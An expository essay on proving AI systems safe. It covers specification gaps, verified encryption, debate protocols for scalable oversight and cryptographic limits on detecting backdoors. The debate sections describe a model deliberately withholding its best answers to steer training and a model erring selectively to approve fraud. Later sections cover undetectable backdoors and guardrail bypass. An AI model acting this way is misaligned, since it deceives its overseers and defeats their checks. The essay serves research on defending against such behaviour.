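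Change alone need not rule out proofs, since the company could revise its payment policy every year and demand a new proof each time. But people often change a policy because something happened that they hadn't foreseen, and the old proof gave no protection against that. Someone also has to decide which changes count, and people who share a system may disagree about this as much as about the original policy.

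Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focuses on the world model. Proving that an action will have no harmful physical effects requires rules that describe the relevant part of the world and accurate measurements of its current state. Dickson argues that people will have neither for the most serious threats from AI. For example, proving that a new molecule is harmless to people would require a model of the human body far more detailed than any biologists have. Even chip designers, who choose every component themselves, typically prove only that parts of a chip are correct and rely on randomised tests for the whole.

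Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim that a world model has to be exact. The model of account takeovers gave only an upper limit on their frequency, and a cautious modeller can set that limit higher. With a limit of 1 in 500, however, the company could no longer prove that a cap of $1,000 a day met its specification. It would have to lower the cap, perhaps so far that the agent couldn't pay ordinary bills. When people know very little about a danger, a model cautious enough to cover it may rule out almost everything useful.

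### What a strong optimiser does to a specification

A specification that works well for a weak system may fail for a powerful one. Suppose that one in a million of the payment plans that meet a company's rules exploits a harmful loophole, and that these plans score better than all the others on the agent's objective, such as saving money. An agent that considers ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one that exploits the loophole. An agent that considers ten million has a better than 99.99% chance, and it will choose such a plan because it scores best. Both agents can prove that they obeyed the same rules.

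Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a related result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people care about several things that compete for limited resources, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Under certain conditions, a system that keeps increasing its objective takes so many resources from the things it omits that people's overall welfare falls without limit. The theorem doesn't apply to every incomplete objective, but it shows why leaving something out can be worse than giving it too little weight.

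This is a problem for any plan to prove alignment from a long list of rules. Each new rule removes some loopholes, but a stronger system can search more thoroughly for the ones that remain.

### Omohundro's narrower aim

Omohundro has responded to such objections by saying that he wants to make infrastructure secure against attack by AI, which is a narrower aim than proving an AI's own behaviour safe. This means software without security holes, encryption without mathematical weaknesses and hardware that doesn't leak signals. Engineers would specify a class of attackers and prove that none of them could do a particular thing, such as extract a key. Secure hardware could then limit how much computing power an AI uses or whether it can copy itself.

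This is much closer to what cryptographers already do. The specification describes a lock, and it can be the same whatever the AI's goals are. The world model can also be smaller, though it still has to cover physical attacks on the hardware.

But it leaves much unprotected. A critic of Omohundro's plan pointed out that an AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere, and Omohundro agreed that hidden AI systems could be a very large problem. He also wants to protect social mechanisms against manipulation, which brings back the question of wants. A good argument should be able to persuade the finance director to sign a large payment, but a misleading one should not. To prove that she can't be manipulated, someone would first have to define the difference between the two kinds of argument.

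### The proof of Signal's encryption

In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind showed how much AI can now prove when people know what to ask for. They verified the core encryption code of Signal, a messaging app whose protocol also protects messages on WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. The proof covers the machine instructions that a phone's processor runs, so it would also expose a mistake made by the software that translated the programmers' code into those instructions.

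Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million lines of the proof concern the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million connect it to the individual instructions. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a lower total of "over three million". Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to read all of it, but people do have to trust about 26,000 lines that contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. Using the higher total of 6.5 million, there are about 250 lines of proof for each line that people must trust.

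The specifications cover precise properties of conversations between two people. One, *forward secrecy*, means that a thief who steals the keys on a phone today can't use them to read earlier messages. Another, *post-compromise security*, means that the protocol can make later messages secret again after a temporary theft of keys. The researchers also proved properties of authentication and of the handshake, in which two phones first agree on a key.

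ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that human experts reviewed every specification. To test the method, the team put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the altered code was insecure. The team had a head start because other researchers had already verified smaller parts of Signal. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google would not disclose what the project cost.

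Other work suggests that such proofs are becoming affordable. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes AI agents that proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code. It reports a cost of a few dollars per line of the original program, though this varied widely between algorithms and models.

Once machines can write the proofs, people have to spend more of their time on the specifications. The DeepMind team said it spent most of its effort on them, and Tom's Hardware quotes its main lesson: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to letting it set its own exam.

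Signal also has a specification gap, because its users want their conversations to stay private and the theorems cover only part of that. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* points out that the team assumed some cryptographic functions were secure without checking their code, and did not cover group chats or accounts used on several devices. An altered app could also copy messages before encrypting them, and a recipient can always show a message to somebody else.

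Still, the specified part is valuable because cryptographers have spent decades working out what secure messaging should mean. Engineers could try to do something similar for the software that runs the invoice agent, and prove that it computes *y* = M(*x*) exactly. But this proof, like a proof of inference, would hold whether the model is good or bad, so they would also need a theorem about what M does with invoices. They could state a theorem about the daily cap or the supplier list, but nobody has a definition of "acts in the company's interest" that they could write in Lean.

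### How far the comparison with encryption goes

The history of encryption does support some of the optimists' hopes. Informal standards failed there too, and the failures helped researchers see what a definition had to rule out. Researchers were also able to improve on the 1982 definition, which assumed that Eve only listened and encrypted messages of her own choice. Around 1990, they defined security against attackers who can also submit altered messages and learn something from how the receiver decrypts them. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that such attacks mattered in practice by using a web server's error messages to decrypt protected sessions. Cryptographers could then repair the affected systems. A definition of alignment could improve in the same way, as long as its early failures were small enough to recover from.

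But semantic security doesn't depend on anyone's values, a feature that is hard to copy. Goldwasser and Micali didn't have to find out which facts about a message its sender cared about, because their definition protects all of them. People also want decryption to give back the original message, a condition that is equally easy to state and doesn't depend on anyone's values either.

A definition of a safe agent in the same spirit can't forbid every effect the user didn't request, because the agent could then do nothing. Even paying a bill reduces the money available for other bills, and it may help one supplier drive another out of business. Somebody therefore has to decide which effects matter.

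It is also harder to agree on whether an aligned system has failed. Anyone who knew the mathematics could confirm that Lipton's trick worked. But when the agent paid a $30,000 bill in four instalments while the director was on holiday, one auditor might call it a breach of trust and another a sensible way to pay a debt on time.

A precise definition can also be impossible to meet. Cryptographers had long hoped to scramble a program so that people could run it but learn nothing else from its code. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues gave a natural definition of this goal and proved that no method could achieve it for every program. Researchers then turned to weaker definitions, some of which have been very useful.

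The history of encryption is therefore a good reason to look for definitions of particular failures, such as leaking a customer's data or exceeding a spending limit. It is much weaker evidence that alignment as a whole has a short definition people have overlooked, because cryptographers could define secrecy without settling what anyone values.

Cryptographers also define things by comparison. Semantic security compares what Eve can learn with the encrypted message to what she can learn without it. Similarly, the invoice agent could be called aligned if a careful bookkeeper would approve its decisions after studying all the evidence. That definition doesn't need a complete list of rules, but it relies on the bookkeeper's judgement, which a verifier can consult and nobody can write out as a program.

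## Can a proof system work when the standard is human judgement?

No one has time to study all the evidence behind every decision an AI makes. Interactive proofs offer some hope, because they let a weak verifier check a much stronger prover. Shamir proved that the questions with interactive proofs (IP) are exactly those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory (PSPACE), a result written as IP = PSPACE. If a person could act as the verifier and an AI as the prover, people might be able to supervise systems much more capable than themselves.

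### Why the classical proofs fail

The proof of Shamir's theorem turns a computation into polynomials and uses the sum-check protocol, in which the verifier tests the prover's polynomial at extra points such as *s* = 3. This works only if somebody can write every step of the computation as an equation. Suppose one step is "Would the bookkeeper consider this price fair?" She can answer that for bills 17 and 18, but not for the extra points, because no bills correspond to them.

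Theorists treat such a judge as an *oracle*, a source of answers that anyone can consult but not analyse. A theorem *relativises* if it remains true when the prover and verifier can consult the same oracle, whatever its answers. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had already shown in 1988 that, with a suitable oracle, some fairly simple claims have no interactive proof.

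To follow their argument, suppose the oracle is a table with a yes or a no for each of the roughly one million questions that 20 bits can encode. The prover claims that every answer is yes, and the verifier has time to look up 100 of them. If the claim is true, an honest prover must be able to convince her. Now suppose somebody changes one random answer to no. A cheating prover can send the messages that the honest prover would have sent before the change. The verifier will notice only if she looks up the changed answer, which has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. With 40-bit questions, the chance falls to about 1 in 10 billion.

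A cleverer protocol wouldn't help, because the argument holds whatever the two parties say to each other. Yet the claim is in PSPACE, since a computer could check the table one entry at a time with very little memory.

Human judgement follows patterns. For example, people who think one price is unfair will usually object to a slightly higher one. But a proof can use these patterns only if somebody has stated them precisely.

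### Adding an opponent

A second prover makes the table easy to check. If it can find the "no" entry, it can point it out, and the verifier only has to look up that one.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using this idea to supervise AI in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question, and training rewards the one that a human judge picks as the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that telling the truth would be the best strategy.

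Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect players can settle every question in PSPACE, and their theorem does relativise. For example, suppose the question is whether White can force a win in a board game within 50 moves. Alice says yes and plays White, and Bob says no and plays Black. If both play perfectly, the winner is right, and the judge only needs to know the rules well enough to see who won.

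But working out perfect play could take far too long on any real computer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) therefore looked for debates in which the honest side needs little more computation than it would take to work out the answer alone, and the judge does much less work than that. They also wanted the honest side to win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

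### A dispute over one bill

Suppose the company asks whether a supplier has overcharged it by more than $50,000 in total over 1,024 bills. The instructions are to go through the bills in order, decide how far each price exceeds a fair one, and keep a running total. A human judge decides what counts as fair.

Alice claims that the total is $50,600. The correct figure is $49,400, because she has counted an overcharge of $1,200 on bill 301, which was fairly priced. The debate proceeds as follows:

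1. Alice states the running total after bill 512, the halfway point. She says it is $25,200. Bob has done the calculation himself and got $24,000, so he challenges the first half.
2. Alice gives the total after bill 256 as $11,900. Bob agrees with that figure, so he challenges bills 257 to 512.
3. They keep halving the disputed range in this way. After ten rounds only bill 301 is left, and Alice has said that the total was $14,300 before it and $15,500 after it.
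4. The judge reads bill 301 and decides whether the price was $1,200 too high.

Alice could have given the correct total of $24,000 in step 1, but then her claim about the second half would have been false. Whatever figure she gives, at least one half contains an error, and Bob knows which. If Alice had been honest, Bob could have challenged any half, and the debate would have ended at a step the judge would confirm.

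In general, for a calculation that takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory, the theorem gives a debate in which the honest side's work is at most proportional to *T* log *T*, and the judge's to *S* log *T*. The number of human judgements is constant. With a million bills, the debate would take twenty rounds and still need only one judgement.

A second protocol uses *cross-examination*, in which the judge can look at selected parts of a debater's statement or question separate copies of a debater that can't see each other's answers. Alice writes out every running total at once, Bob names the entry that is wrong, and the judge reads only that entry and whatever it depends on, so the judge's work no longer depends on *S*.

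*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read. For a calculation with a million logic gates (the basic operations of a computer chip), the judge reads 23 bits. Bob needs 20 to say which gate is wrong, and the other three are that gate's output and its two inputs. However, the paper assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and a bit from a logic gate is much easier to check than the fairness of a price.

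The debaters do nearly all the work. To be sure of winning, Bob has to repeat the whole calculation and predict what the judge would say about each of the 1,024 bills. If he predicts wrongly about bill 40, he might challenge the wrong half and lose, even though Alice lied about bill 301. The 2023 paper acknowledges that AI systems may be worse at predicting human judgement than its model assumes.

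People judge the debates only during training. Once the system is in use, Alice and Bob still debate, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

### When judges disagree

Two sensible bookkeepers may disagree about whether a price is fair. To allow for this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat each human answer as random, with some probability of being yes. At each step Alice states that probability, and the debaters randomly draw yes or no with that probability. Each debater contributes a number to the draw without seeing the other's, so neither can control the result. Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.

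One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, a group of people assess the study. Alice wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to 3/4.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long calculation, so the theorem needs a stability condition. A calculation is *K-Lipschitz* if changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ always changes the probability of the final result by less than *K*δ. Suppose a payment plan must pass all of 1,000 separate checks. The plan is certain to pass if every check is, but it passes only about 37% of the time if each check passes with probability 99.9%. Changing the probability of each answer by 0.1 percentage points has changed the probability of the result by 63 points,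 so *K* is more than 600.

The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the protocol saves work only when *K* is well below the square root of *T*. For 1,000 steps the square root is about 32, so the protocol doesn't save work on the payment plan. It is more likely to save work when a conclusion rests on the balance of a lot of evidence.

Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step. A tighter analysis would lower that number, but the theorem shows only that it won't grow with the length of the calculation. The honest side is also guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, so the company would have to repeat the debate more than a hundred times and take the majority result to bring the chance of error below 1%.

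### Flaws that neither side can find

These protocols require Alice to work through a complete argument that a person could in principle check. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every part works. A more flexible approach is to break the argument down only where somebody disputes it. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims, Bob challenges one of them, and she splits that one further.

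Beth Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this approach in 2020, after tests with human debaters. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

The standard example uses prime numbers. Let *x* be a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, which neither debater knows. Alice claims that *x* is prime. Bob can show that she is wrong with a fast test called Miller–Rabin, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Alice splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of *x*. Bob knows that one of her ten claims is false, but he would have to factor *x* to find out which. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. Alice then splits the range he chose into ten again, and after six rounds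 the chance that he has guessed right every time is one in a million.

The difficulty of factoring, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest relied on to protect signers from forgers, protects the liar in this example. Bob could explain the Miller–Rabin test to the judge instead, but in other debates he may have good reason to doubt an argument without being able to show what is wrong with it.

### Prover-estimator debate

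*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes Bob's job easier by having him estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the flaw. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

In the prime number example, Bob first gives Alice's main claim a probability of zero. When she makes her ten smaller claims, he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with his first estimate, because if any of the ten is false, *x* isn't prime.

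Alice then picks one of the ten claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, her reward depends on the size of his error. If she knew which range contained the factor, she could pick the claim about that range and show that his 90% should have been zero. But she doesn't know, so she will probably pick a true claim, where his error is only 10 percentage points. If she splits that claim into ten in the same way, his error at the next level will usually be about one point. The process continues until a claim is small enough for a person to judge.

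The protocol's soundness theorem covers every strategy Alice might use, including ones where nobody can find the flaw. For each strategy, there is a Bob with limited computation relative to hers who can keep her average reward low if she often gives wrong answers. The limit is generous because it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims Alice makes at a time. When *q* is ten, that factor is about a billion. The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find this Bob, because constructing him requires already knowing the right answers.

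The protocol works less well on honest arguments. Suppose *x* really is prime and Alice's ten claims are all true. A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates as before, and his error on each claim would still be only 10 points. A correct argument that depends on every step can therefore look much like an obfuscated one.

The theorem therefore guarantees that an honest Alice will do well only if her argument is *ρ-stable*: if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For the ten claims about factors, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

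The difference affects how long training takes. If every claim splits into ten and the debate is six levels deep, Bob would need about a million debates to catch one hidden flaw if he picked claims at random. With ρ = 4, the prover-estimator protocol gives a useful training signal after a number of debates roughly proportional to 4⁶, or 4,096.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but doesn't let false claims through. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable in this sense, so the paper suggests having the debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean and using debate for less exact ones.

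The first published version of the main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found a mistake in the definition of stability and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### One prover and a spot check

Debate needs two models of similar ability, and at least one of them has to tell the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic and go back to a single prover. But Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan have proved that no single-prover system can work for every calculation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on all the oracle's answers, the verifier would have to check each one.

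Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the calculation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the answers are wrong. Suppose the supplier actually overcharged the company by $20,000, and no false judgement could add more than $1,200 to the total. A prover who wants to claim that the total is above $50,000 would have to lie about at least 26 of the 1,024 bills, or about 2.5% of them. The protocol has three steps:

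1. The prover judges all the bills and commits to his list of judgements with a Merkle tree, as in provable inference.
2. He gives a short cryptographic proof that the listed judgements lead to a total above $50,000. This no longer involves an oracle, because the judgements are now just data.
3. The verifier picks 80 bills at random, and a person checks the prover's judgements of them.

If 26 judgements are false, the verifier has about a 1 in 8 chance of missing them all. Checking 160 bills lowers that chance to below 2%. The company needs far more human judgements than in a debate, but it doesn't have to rely on Bob. The method would probably have missed Alice's original lie, which was about a single bill, because a sample of 80 would have had only an 8% chance of including it.

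Chen and colleagues also describe a protocol that needs just one query if the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. People can put a database into that form, but nobody has shown that human judgement follows such a polynomial.

They argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people are the judges, since people make mistakes anyway. A company could make a calculation more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. But this helps only if the people asked make different mistakes. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated.

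### What happened when people tried it

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on reading comprehension in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it. A judge who hadn't read the story then chose between the answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. When weaker language models were the judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

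These are large improvements, but the debaters' advantage was that they had read a text the judge hadn't and could quote from it. A person supervising a more capable AI may have all the same documents and still understand them less well than the AI does.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with language models as debaters and judges. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate again gave better results than letting the judge answer alone. In tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed. In every task, debate did better than *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

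In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to check. They then trained a small verifier model together with a prover that played two roles. In the "helpful" role, the prover tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in the "sneaky" role it tried to get wrong solutions accepted.

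The researchers also asked people to check the solutions within a time limit. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, so the training also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. The helpful prover gained less accuracy than a model trained only to get the right answers.

The models in all three experiments are more than two years old. Today's models are much more capable, which could make them better at exposing lies, telling lies or both. None of the experiments tested the prover-estimator protocol, and UK AISI has listed testing it with people or current AI systems as an open problem.

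### From a good game to a good model

The theorems describe a game in which correct answers earn the highest reward. The main result for prover-estimator debate is about an *equilibrium*, where Alice's strategy is nearly the best available to her, given that Bob will respond nearly as well as he can. At equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided that on all but very few questions she can answer every smaller claim in her arguments and the arguments are stable. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and arguments three levels deep, she answers more than 95% of questions correctly if neither condition fails on more than 1 question in 25,600.

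Nobody has proved that training a large neural network leads to such an equilibrium. Training might stop at a poor strategy, as it can in ordinary machine learning. A capable model might also interfere with its own training by never giving its best answer, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Training can only reinforce answers that the model tries, so the model would not learn to give that answer more often. UK AISI thinks that ruling this out will probably require some understanding of what happens inside the model.

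The theorems also take the judge's answers as the standard of truth. If bookkeepers tend to trust a forged invoice because it looks professional, Alice can win by steering the debate towards that invoice. Even if Bob knows it's forged, he loses unless he can convince the judge. UK AISI researchers are looking for protocols that would still work if people were wrong about some unknown fraction of questions. The result of such a debate would be "uncertain" whenever those errors could change the answer. These protocols would still require an assumption about how often people are wrong.

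Being correct is also different from being honest. The theorems don't guarantee anything about what Alice will say when a question has no stable argument. The institute would like a definition of honesty that requires her to at least give her best guess, but nobody has found one that leads to a proof.

Even a very low error rate might not be enough. In standard learning theory, the remaining errors fall at random among the questions. A model with harmful goals could make its errors selectively, for example by handling thousands of small bills correctly and approving one large fraudulent payment.

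The trained model may also be less honest in use, when it has no opponent, and the theorems don't cover what it does outside the debate. The institute suggests continuing to train the model on the work it does after release, so that new kinds of dishonesty would soon lose reward. But a bad action could do harm before training corrected it. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore suggests that this approach could work only for low-stakes uses, and only if researchers also solve obfuscated arguments, exploration hacking and the problem of unreliable judges. An invoice agent that can pay at most $1,000 a day might count as low-stakes, because the company can find a mistake and retrain the agent before losing much money, but an agent that can send $30,000 in a single payment probably wouldn't.

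## Can anyone certify a trained model by examining it?

The theorems about debate don't cover what a model does outside a debate. An auditor who has the finished model's weights might try to learn this directly from them. She would work out how the model treats every possible invoice and certify that no invoice makes it pay a fraudster.

Several theorems from logic and cryptography limit what an examiner can achieve. The theorems from logic concern all possible programs, while those from cryptography assume that certain problems are computationally hard and, in some cases, that somebody dishonest trained the model.

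### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property. The theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what programs do rather than how they are written.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever pay account 13. Suppose one could. Given any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q with its payments switched off and then, if Q finishes, pays account 13. The new program pays that account if and only if Q finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

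The auditor has only one network to examine. It does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, and if the length of prompts and replies is limited, there are only finitely many cases. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent her from trying them all, but she wouldn't have enough time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the number of possible prompts has more than 4,800 digits. An agent that runs indefinitely and writes its own programs comes closer to Rice's setting. Even there, the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the DeepMind team's proofs about Signal's code.

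### Gödel and guardrails

Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, draws a more sweeping conclusion from logic. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it, whatever the design of the AI. He treats the guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if it finds a valid proof. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

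1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words.
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts *x*, it is therefore true that every program that prints *x* is longer than *n* bits.
3. Suppose the checker could prove this about some *x*. A program could then search through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such an *x*, and print it. The only part of this program that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself. Writing down a million takes 20 bits, so for large *n* the program is much shorter than *n* bits. It would have printed a prompt that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction.

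So there are true statements about how short a program could print *x* that the checker can't prove. But a guardrail only has to detect whether *x* is forbidden, and the argument doesn't show that this is ever difficult. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks, so the guardrails have already caught every *x* in the proof.

A simple counterexample is a guardrail that lets through only a hundred approved prompts, which stops every harmful prompt as long as none of the hundred is harmful. Vassilev also gives a version for prompts of limited length, but it has the same gap. In one of its two cases, the checker "fails" only because the statement it is supposed to prove is false.

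Real guardrails may still be as weak as Vassilev believes. He cites a public competition, reported in 2025, in which attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. His advice to keep searching for prompts that get through and to update the policy is sensible with or without the theorem. The guardrails' weakness probably comes more from the specification gap than from Gödel's theorem.

### What cryptography rules out

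A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only on inputs chosen by whoever planted it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient examination will find.

The scope of this result depends on what the examiner can see. If she can only send the model inputs and read its answers, the result covers any model, provided secure digital signatures exist. If she also has the weights and the training data, it covers only certain learning methods that rely on random features. UK AISI's research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography* notes that the method needs a network with special algebraic structure, and lists the existence of a more general method as an open problem. The theorem rules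 out a procedure that could certify every model as free of backdoors. Because of these limits, it doesn't show that a backdoor in an ordinary language model would be undetectable, or that ordinary training would ever create one.

A related result concerns guardrails that filter a model's inputs or outputs. According to *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no filter that uses much less compute than the model can be guaranteed to block every harmful request while letting harmless ones through.

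This result assumes that the filter's designer can query the model but can't look inside it. It also concerns only worst-case guarantees, so a filter that uses little compute might still catch nearly every harmful prompt people send in practice. The paper concludes that intelligence can't be separated from judgment, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a small model can reliably supervise a large one. But the result doesn't affect the bank's check of each payment order against a written rule.

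### A game between attacker and defender

If nobody can tell whether a model contains a backdoor, the auditor could instead check each input as it arrives and try to tell whether it triggers the hidden behaviour. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. For simplicity, a model is a function that outputs yes or no, and both players know the class of functions it comes from.

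1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2. She has to say which.

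The defender sees the full description of the function and can try it on random inputs. The class is *defendable* if she has a strategy that wins with high probability, even against an attacker who knows her strategy.

The order of these steps matters. Suppose every function in the class holds exactly one of a million equally likely invoices and pays the rest. If the original function holds invoice 12 and the trigger turns out to be invoice 700, the attacker must change the answer on 700, so his function holds 700 and pays everything else. The defender then wins almost every time by raising an alarm whenever the function holds the invoice she is given.

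But if the attacker could choose *f* after seeing the trigger, he could start with a function that holds invoice 700 and replace it with one that holds invoice 12. In both cases the defender would see an ordinary function paying an apparently random invoice, and she could do no better than guess at random.

### The link to learning

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on ε and on the *VC dimension* of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "hold any bill above this amount" have VC dimension 1, because the cutoff can be set to hold or pay any single bill, but no cutoff holds the smaller of two bills and pays the larger. If each of 10,000 suppliers has its own cutoff, the VC dimension is 10,000.

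Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to a maximum of 1/2. A smaller ε helps her because the attacker must make a narrower change, which tends to require a strange function. But if there are 10,000 suppliers and he may change 1 bill in 10,000, he can choose one typical bill for each supplier and move one supplier's cutoff, and the resulting function looks as normal as the original.

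To win, the defender tries to work out what the original function would have output. She labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function's outputs and uses them to predict the output for the input in front of her. If the suspect function's actual output differs from the prediction, she counts that as a vote for a backdoor. She repeats this with fresh samples and goes with the majority. With ε at 1 in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 inputs has at most a 1 in 5 chance of including one whose output the attacker changed. For a class of VC dimension 10, she wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

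This strategy can take far too long to run. But if a fast algorithm can learn any function in the class from examples (in the "probably approximately correct", or PAC, sense), the defender can use that algorithm to make her predictions. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable.

The other extreme is the class of all reasonably sized circuits, which includes all reasonably sized neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than chance on this class. The proof assumes that one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation, one of the weaker definitions that researchers studied after Barak's impossibility result, rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin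 and Amit Sahai showed how to do this under well-studied assumptions.

The theorem rules out a defence that works for every circuit, but it leaves open whether one exists for some narrower class that contains the networks people actually train.

### Defence without learning

Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. The defender counts the tests the tree runs on a given input and flags the input if there are too many.

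Suppose each input is a random string of bits, each question is about one bit, and the original tree has at most 1,000 end points. Only about one input in a million reaches any given end point that is 20 questions deep, so at most one input in a thousand goes that deep. If both the original tree and the backdoored one reached the trigger in fewer than 20 questions, they would disagree on every input that gives the same answers to those questions, which is at least one input in 275 billion. An attacker who must change fewer inputs than that therefore needs the trigger to be at least 20 questions deep in one of the trees. The trigger is random, so it probably isn't that deep in the original tree, and it must then be that deep in the backdoored one. The defender wins at least 99.9% of the time by raising the alarm whenever the trigger takes 20 or more questions to reach.

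This takes no longer than running the tree once, whereas a learning algorithm would need many examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic* because it relies on how the function computed its answer. They warn that other mechanistic defences may need to be more sophisticated. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every part receives only combinations of inputs that are common in normal use, so looking for unusual activity in its parts would not reveal the backdoor.

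UK AISI says a central theoretical challenge is to find a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. Decision trees may not meet this requirement, because they may be efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues found a class with both properties, but it is artificial. It consists of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker can't find one that nearly matches the original. They suggest looking next at shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits.

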